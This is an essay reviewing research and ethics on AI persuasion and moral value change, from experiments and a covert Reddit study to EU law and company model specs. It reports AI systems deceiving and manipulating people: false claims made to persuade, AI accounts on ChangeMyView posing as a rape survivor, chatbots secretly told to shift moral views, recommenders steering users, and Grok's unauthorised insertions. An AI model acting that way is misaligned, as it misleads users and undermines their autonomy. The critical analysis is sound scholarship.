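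The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI system checked more than 466,000 of these claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

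The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. That is only mildly reassuring, because people in the 2026 experiments were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

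### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 research, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from their first three experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate check about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

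The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and about a third of the original participants did not take part. Most participants had only a few conversations, so the follow-up also can't show what happens to people who consult a chatbot every day. Still, it is the best evidence available on how long these effects last, and it suggests that a single conversation has only a small lasting effect on most people's political opinions. Changes in some beliefs may last longer. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that this effect had not changed significantly two months later.

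### Attitudes, moral judgments and values

A person's attitude to a policy can change while their values stay the same. Suppose Nadia supports rent control because she wants poor families to have somewhere to live. A chatbot makes a dozen factual claims about landlords who sold their flats when rents were capped, and she turns against the policy. She still wants poor families to have homes, and has changed only her view of how to achieve that. If the claims were false, the chatbot has misled her about housing without changing her values. Persuasion that works by supplying information seems especially likely to change attitudes in this way.

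A change in Nadia's values would have wider effects. If she had come to care less about the poor, her views on school meals and taxes would probably change too, even though the chatbot had never mentioned them. She might also behave differently when helping someone was expensive. The policy experiments did not test for these effects.

Some experiments come closer to testing moral change by asking about right and wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one such paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. In one of its everyday dilemmas, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In the first of three experiments, 189 people read advice to act either selfishly or unselfishly before they answered. Those who read the selfish advice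 gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons in the advice mattered. Everyone received advice to take the selfish option. Some read sensible arguments for it, some a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma, and some absurd arguments, such as that aliens reward shrewd laptop sellers. The absurd arguments pushed people about 7 points away from the selfish option, but the sensible arguments worked no better than the bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's advice as long as it seems good enough, without being moved by its reasons.

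This appears to conflict with the finding that more claims persuade more. The difference may be due to what people already know. Few people can readily recall facts about housing supply, but anyone can see that $300 is more than $200 and that promises should be kept. The summary of the dilemma also repeated both prices, so people who read it saw the main selfish reason. Deference is still a plausible explanation, especially since *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that people tend to move towards an AI's moral advice even though they trust it less than a human's.

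Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, based on 53 participants recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who worked badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 after two weeks. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed only in neutral terms stayed about the same.

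The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, so it always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The neutral discussions are a poor check on this because their ratings averaged about 5.4, already near the middle, and upward and downward drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled the problem out, but the sample is small, so the result needs repeating. The design of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) is less open to this objection. Researchers randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots with different moral programming, had them discuss 20 dilemmas with it, and tested them again later without it.

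These experiments bear on moral change, because a lasting change in how someone judges nepotism is a change in a moral belief. But it is too narrow to call a change of "values". In the Hong Kong experiment, even people's views on how severely to punish the same acts changed little and inconsistently.

### AI as a mediator

A chatbot can also help people who disagree find common ground without taking a side. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements meant to represent the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the one likely to rank highest overall. Members then criticised that statement, and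 the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements gave some weight to minority views while respecting the majority's position. But participants wrote to the system and never talked to one another, so they missed much of what happens in a citizens' assembly. The increased agreement may also not last beyond the session. In the Lyon experiment on dividing money, much of the rich members' shift towards equality disappeared once they joined new groups.

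Later projects have used AI on a larger scale, mostly to organise opinions rather than change them. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's ideas online. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, grouped and summarised the results. The summaries can show what residents already agree on, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

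### A covert experiment on Reddit

Participants in the laboratory experiments knew they were in a study, though not always its purpose, but users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView were studied without their knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts.

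In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Personalised comments did little better than generic ones, which fits the findings of the 2025 experiments. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, so the results were never peer reviewed.

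Even if the figures are right, they don't show how easily AI changes people's minds in general. ChangeMyView attracts people who are willing to reconsider, and they can award a delta for a small change. Nobody checked later whether the new views lasted. The experiment does show that people can argue with an AI for months on a busy forum without recognising it, and that the AI's invented life stories gave them false evidence they couldn't check.

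### When users ask for the verdict

Chatbot users, most of whom are not the target of a campaign, may ask who was right in a quarrel or whether to leave a partner. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such exchanges in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, listed Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as their affiliation. Claude models also rated the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' private exchanges. The researchers published their rating instructions, but outsiders can't check the conversations.

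One thing they measured was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand over their moral judgments to the AI, so that its values might replace their own. It has four levels:

- **None:** the AI helps the user to clarify her own values.
- **Mild:** she occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** she regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person".
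- **Severe:** she systematically leaves moral judgment to it, and might say "I only trust your ethical guidance".

More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels, since rating a severe case as moderate would meet it.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 10,000 severe cases daily. In the moderate and severe cases, users most often wanted the AI to judge someone in their lives. The AI would call a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and sometimes tell the user to leave, and users seldom objected.

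Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 exchanges from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The cause is unclear. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

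Users gave a thumbs up to exchanges with moderate or severe potential more often than to exchanges in general, and the same was true for value judgments. Training a chatbot simply to please users might therefore teach it to give more verdicts. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

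None of this shows that anyone's values changed. A woman might ask Claude whether her boyfriend was wrong to read her messages, and thank it when it says yes. But she may already have thought so, and her sister would probably have told her the same. A single transcript doesn't show what she valued before the conversation or some time afterwards, and researchers would need to know both to find a change.

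Sharma and colleagues searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user's regret about following the AI's judgment. They found no such case involving value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. But a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may not return to say so, and one whose values have shifted gradually may not regret the change.

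## Whether persuasion by AI can produce legitimate moral change

An experiment can measure how much a chatbot changes people's views without showing whether it was acceptable to change them. The effect might be the same size whether the chatbot talked a man out of a prejudice or into it. For cases like these, Ammann asks whether the person directs the change and can stop it.

### The value change problem

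Ammann's argument has three premises:

1. Human values can change. People replace old values, add new ones and refine those they have, as when someone who prizes honesty learns that bluntness can be cruel.
2. Some of these changes are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and they will get better at it.

She concludes that developers should build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem.

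One objection to the first premise is that people's basic values never change, or at least that people shouldn't want them to. On this view, an apparently new value is only a new opinion about how to serve an old one. But even people who argue this way tend to admit that few people's values are so tidy. And someone who is tricked into despising her neighbours has grounds for complaint even if her basic values did not change.

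The third premise is plausible, since friends, schools and television already affect what people value. How urgent the problem is depends on how large the effect is, and there is less evidence about that. In the biggest experiments on persuasion, more than half of a chatbot's effect on political opinions had faded after a month. But Ammann worries mainly about systems that people use every day.

### Making people easier to predict

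Her first risk, causing illegitimate change, can arise without anyone trying to persuade. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it affects what it predicts. For example, a recommender system's prediction of what a user wants determines what they see, which can change what they want.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the settings *θ* that make the average error as small as possible on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the source itself depends on the settings, so the quantity to minimise is

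R(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from D(*θ*),

where *z* is what people do, ℓ is the error in predicting it, and D(*θ*) is how people behave once the system is running. There are now two ways to reduce the error. The system can get better at predicting what people do, or it can change D(*θ*) so that they do more predictable things.

Suppose a food app guesses that a customer will order a burger for dinner, which she does half the time. If the app keeps putting burgers at the top of the menu until she orders one nine times in ten, its guess will be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, although its prediction method has not improved. Ammann counts such changes as illegitimate because the customer took no active part in them and the menu's design made it harder for her to correct course. Ammann expects the same pressure to make people's values simpler, more alike or more polarised.

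This may overstate the pressure towards predictability. Many recommender systems only choose the item that a user is most likely to click on now, and a stream of clickbait could make her less predictable. Systems that plan ahead to keep people engaged have a stronger incentive to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, cite simulations as evidence that this happens, but simulated users may be easier to steer than real ones. Ammann accepts that the pressure comes partly from the commercial use of these systems. But removing the profit motive wouldn't remove the problem. A charity that trained an assistant to keep users satisfied for a year might find that the assistant had learned to make them easier to satisfy.

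### Losing the chance to change

The second risk is that AI systems will prevent changes that people could legitimately have made. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses the term value collapse for what can happen when people turn a rich value into a simple measure. A school that grades its students directs everyone's attention to what grades measure. Curiosity and wisdom don't show up in the grades, so teachers and students may stop noticing them, and then nobody can see that the grades have left something out.

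AI systems could make this worse by applying a measure more thoroughly than people do. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. Software that filters applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate before the manager sees her. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a man's present tastes may never show him the hobby that would have changed those tastes.

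Preventing a change seems less serious than causing one, since the man remains free to look for hobbies elsewhere. Ammann replies that it would be authoritarian for a society to arbitrarily stop people from developing new values. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what matters and so have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. These are good arguments against blocking people, but an unhelpful list of suggestions doesn't block anyone. The charge becomes fairer as people have fewer alternatives, for example if every large employer uses the same filter. Ammann also grants that well-designed systems might help people examine and refine their values.

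### Shifts that nobody notices

A change of values might be objectionable just because the person is unaware of it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that a change in values is authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and acts.

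They cite two experiments. In one, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) had people classify medical images with the help of a biased AI system, and the participants kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In the other, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. The participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

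Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts could build up over years of use until people hold values that conflict with their deepest commitments. This is a conjecture, because the first experiment measured mistakes about images and the second measured an opinion shortly after the task. People who didn't notice that the assistant was biased could still have noticed their own change of mind if they had written down their opinion beforehand and compared it with their later one.

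*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarises two objections Aboodi made in a 2025 reply. The first is that inauthentic shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem in themselves. The second is that concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is unique to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

The best case for the first objection is that people's moral views commonly shift without their noticing. A woman who moves from a village to a city may become more tolerant over ten years without noticing it, and nobody thinks her tolerance is defective. If a similar shift through AI is wrong, something other than its being unnoticed must make it wrong, and manipulation is the obvious candidate.

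Manipulation isn't the only possible objection to persuasion by AI. A city exposes people to many conflicting influences that nobody fully controls, whereas one company can adjust what its assistant tells everybody. If the company has no aim for its users' values, most definitions won't count its influence as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes this point about social media, where it is often impossible to find anyone with a manipulative intention or attitude. He argues that the wrong is the risk to users' autonomy, because the algorithms often lead people to act for no real reason, or for reasons unconnected to their wider commitments. Part of the disagreement is about the word "manipulation". By Klenk's definition, a company is a manipulator if it wants people to stay on its app and doesn't care whether they have reason to.

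Aboodi's second objection also has some force. In a community where living well means being faithful to one's parents or to God, asking whether a value is "really mine" may seem self-absorbed. But people there can still object, in their own terms, to unnoticed shifts in values. A grandmother doesn't need the concept of authenticity to complain that her grandson has lost his sense of duty to his family after years of advice from an American chatbot. Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that language models' answers are close to American values, so anyone who distrusts the export of Western ideals has a reason to share their concern.

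The most defensible position seems to be that an unnoticed shift is always a fault in the process but doesn't always wrong the person. Nobody wronged the woman in the city, but a chatbot's makers wrong its users if they intended the shift or knew of the risk and didn't tell them.

### One conversation, changed one feature at a time

Viktor believes that Roma people are criminals by nature. He says so to a chatbot, knowing that it is one, and asks for the best case against his view. In ten minutes it makes 40 accurate claims about crime figures, schools, policing and the history of persecution. The claims arrive much faster than he can check them, but he can stop at any time and keep the transcript. By the end he thinks he was wrong, and he still thinks so a year later.

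The main worry about this process is its speed. But people learn most of what they know by trusting others, and Viktor can test the chatbot without checking everything it said. If 12 of its 40 claims had been false, about the proportion in the most persuasive conditions of the British experiments, checking five at random would have given him an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If only four had been false, the chance would have been 43 per cent. Checking can't show him what the chatbot left out, so he should also ask someone else for the other side.

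The table lists the verdicts on the original case and five variations. "Weaker" means the change is less acceptable than in the original case but does not clearly fail.

| What is different | Outcome criterion | Process criterion | Ammann's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Viktor thinks the chatbot is a person | Passes | Weaker | Weaker |
| 12 of the 40 claims are false | Passes | Fails | Weaker |
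| A ministry secretly set the goal | Passes | Weaker | Weaker |
| Viktor can't pause or reread | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The chatbot argues for the prejudice | Fails | Depends on what it left out | Depends on what it left out |

**Disclosure.** The 40 claims are no less true if Viktor thinks a person is making them. But he may then take their number as a sign that the case is unusually strong, when a chatbot could have produced 40 claims for almost any view. If the chatbot also invents a childhood in a Roma family, as some of the Reddit accounts invented experiences, it gives him false evidence, and the process fails.

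If an AI persuades Viktor with false claims, he is misinformed, so the process fails even though his new view is right. He may also abandon that view if he learns the claims were false, which gives someone who judges by outcomes a reason to care about accuracy too. Ammann's test works less well here, because Viktor can direct and stop a conversation even when it is full of falsehoods.

**Who set the goal.** Suppose Viktor only wanted help with a tax form, but the ministry running the chatbot had told it to bring up the Roma. He never chose to reconsider his views, which makes him more like Finley, who drifted into jazz, than like Daniel, who set out to understand it. Yet the ministry gave him true and relevant reasons, so by Klenk's definition it didn't manipulate him. An openly labelled campaign with the same 40 claims would be hard to criticize.

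**The chance to pause.** If the messages vanish after a few seconds and Viktor has to sit through them to get his form, he can't check the claims or stop the process. This seems the worst of the four changes to the method, because it also stops him from correcting for the others.

**The direction of the change.** Suppose the chatbot instead talks Viktor's tolerant sister into prejudice against Roma people, using 40 true stories about crimes by Roma people. Someone who judges by outcome would immediately condemn this change. Someone who judges by process must apply the same standard to her conversation as to Viktor's, but can object that the stories mislead her about how common such crimes are. Because the prejudice depends on factual errors, a fair selection of facts will count against it. Other moral changes may involve no factual error. If the chatbot used full and balanced information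 to persuade Viktor that he owes nothing to poor people abroad, it might be that only a judgment about the outcome could condemn the change.

### From one person to millions

Even if every conversation is as fair as Viktor's, a hundred million of them could harm a society. In the earlier example, 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, and their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all consult one chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time and adopt its answer, each voter becomes more accurate. But the majority is then right only when the chatbot is, so its accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

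Even partial deference causes this loss. If each voter copies the chatbot on a random fifth of occasions and otherwise judges alone, each is right 58 per cent of the time and the majority only about 73 per cent. Each voter is more accurate than before, but the majority is less accurate because the voters now share the chatbot's errors.

In an experiment on creative writing by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from an AI system, but those stories were also more like one another. AI may not affect moral views in the same way, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Less disagreement can also be an improvement, as it was when people came to agree that slavery is wrong. But it is dangerous when people agree because they asked the same adviser, since fewer of them will notice its mistakes.

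Whoever owns the adviser also gains power over everyone who uses it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The change was so clumsy that users noticed at once. One that moved opinion by a single percentage point would be invisible in any one conversation but could still decide a close referendum. Even if an owner never does this, users depend on the owner's restraint. Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people may be overwhelmed if they face complex decisions without help, but may let outsiders control how they choose if they rely on AI agents. He wants systems that support decentralised truth-seeking instead of centralised rhetoric.

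Good advice to individuals can also have a political drawback. Queloz (2025) warns in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* that personalised advisers may turn structural injustices into private challenges. If ten thousand exhausted warehouse workers each ask how to cope and get sound advice about sleep, the advice helps each of them, but they might have done better to ask one another why they were all so tired.

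### Respecting how people want to change

One group of safeguards would let users decide what influence they accept. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to learn users' meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. She may also care about how her tastes form. If a system could predict that a recommendation would change her, it could ask first, much as film ratings warn viewers.

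Other researchers have proposed comparing users with what they would have been like without the system, or penalising "unnatural" shifts. Ashton and Franklin object that some people are glad that a recommender changed them, and that only their meta-preferences can separate these changes from unwelcome ones. They also point out that a system could get around their own proposal by first changing a user's meta-preferences and then making changes that she now welcomes. Relying on a fixed record of what she wanted earlier would prevent this, but it would also hold her to wishes she may have outgrown for good reasons.

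This safeguard tests the process against each user's own standards but does not test the outcome, so a man who wants to become more ruthless would get the help he asked for.

### Advisers that reason with the user

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised adviser that builds one model of the user as he is and another of the person he hopes to become. When the user's wishes change, the adviser must decide whether to follow the new ones or hold him to the old ones. A man who pledged to give away much of his income and now says that utilitarianism is too demanding may have changed his mind, or he may just be finding it hard to pay.

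Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser asks what changed, points out conflicts between what the user says and does, and explains its own doubts. An abrupt and poorly explained change needs a better justification than a small one. The user makes the decision, and the adviser may not veto it or coerce the user. Lang recognizes that users may defer to the adviser anyway, especially if they are isolated or consult it constantly, so he would have it influence them cautiously by default.

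Queloz objects that the user and the adviser aren't equals in a dispute about what the user values, because the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if 30 close friends and relatives said the same thing. This comparison favours Queloz more than Lang allows, because the adviser both keeps the records and chooses which to mention, while thirty friends can contradict one another and don't all work for the same company. Lang would prevent outside interference by letting the adviser take in only what its user provides, but he concedes that making companies comply is a separate problem. On politics, he replies that an adviser will turn political problems into private ones only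 for users who already see them that way.

Co-reasoning is mainly a standard for the process of moral change, not its outcome. It could help an aspiring eugenicist become more effective, although Lang expects bad values to survive self-examination less well than good ones. He also considers excluding views far outside accepted moral debate, which would constrain outcomes too. But the excluded views would depend on what a society accepted at the time, and in 1800 they might have included some that should have been allowed.

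### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the article, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

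Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission adopted guidelines on it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they treat a practice as prohibited only if it meets all of the ban's conditions. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, which partly addresses Graff's concern about algorithms with no manipulator behind them.

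Article 5 therefore judges both process and outcome, and the ban applies only when a use of AI fails on both. A chatbot that deceived Viktor out of his prejudice would probably be lawful, because he suffers no significant harm. A chatbot that led his sister into the same prejudice by honest argument would probably be lawful too. This is sensible for a ban with heavy fines, since regulators shouldn't punish every white lie or bad opinion. But the article concerns behaviour and decisions, so it is poorly suited to values that shift slowly over hundreds of conversations, where nobody can identify the decision that went wrong.

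### What the companies ask of their own systems

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets a stricter standard of process than the law does. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason given is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them could affect society far more than one person could. The constitution limits outcomes through separate rules about harm. As the Prindle Institute points out, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules in the document. This suits moral conversations, which vary widely, but it makes breaches harder for outsiders to identify.

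The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar the company's models from steering users towards an agenda of their own. On contested moral questions, the models should normally explain the main perspectives without taking a side, but they should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. This standard mainly governs the process of persuasion, but it also constrains the outcome. The Spec also prohibits political persuasion that exploits the traits of a particular person or group, but allows persuasive political text for a general audience. That restriction may miss the larger danger, because large numbers of factual claims made chatbots much more persuasive in the British experiments, while personal information made very little difference.

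Neither document would stop Viktor from asking for the case against his prejudice, and both would count against an AI inventing a Roma childhood to win him over. But the companies write and interpret these standards and can revise them, so the standards offer limited protection against the owners. Queloz proposes letting the public contest the norms such advisers follow. Lang agrees, but has reservations about how far democratic control should go.
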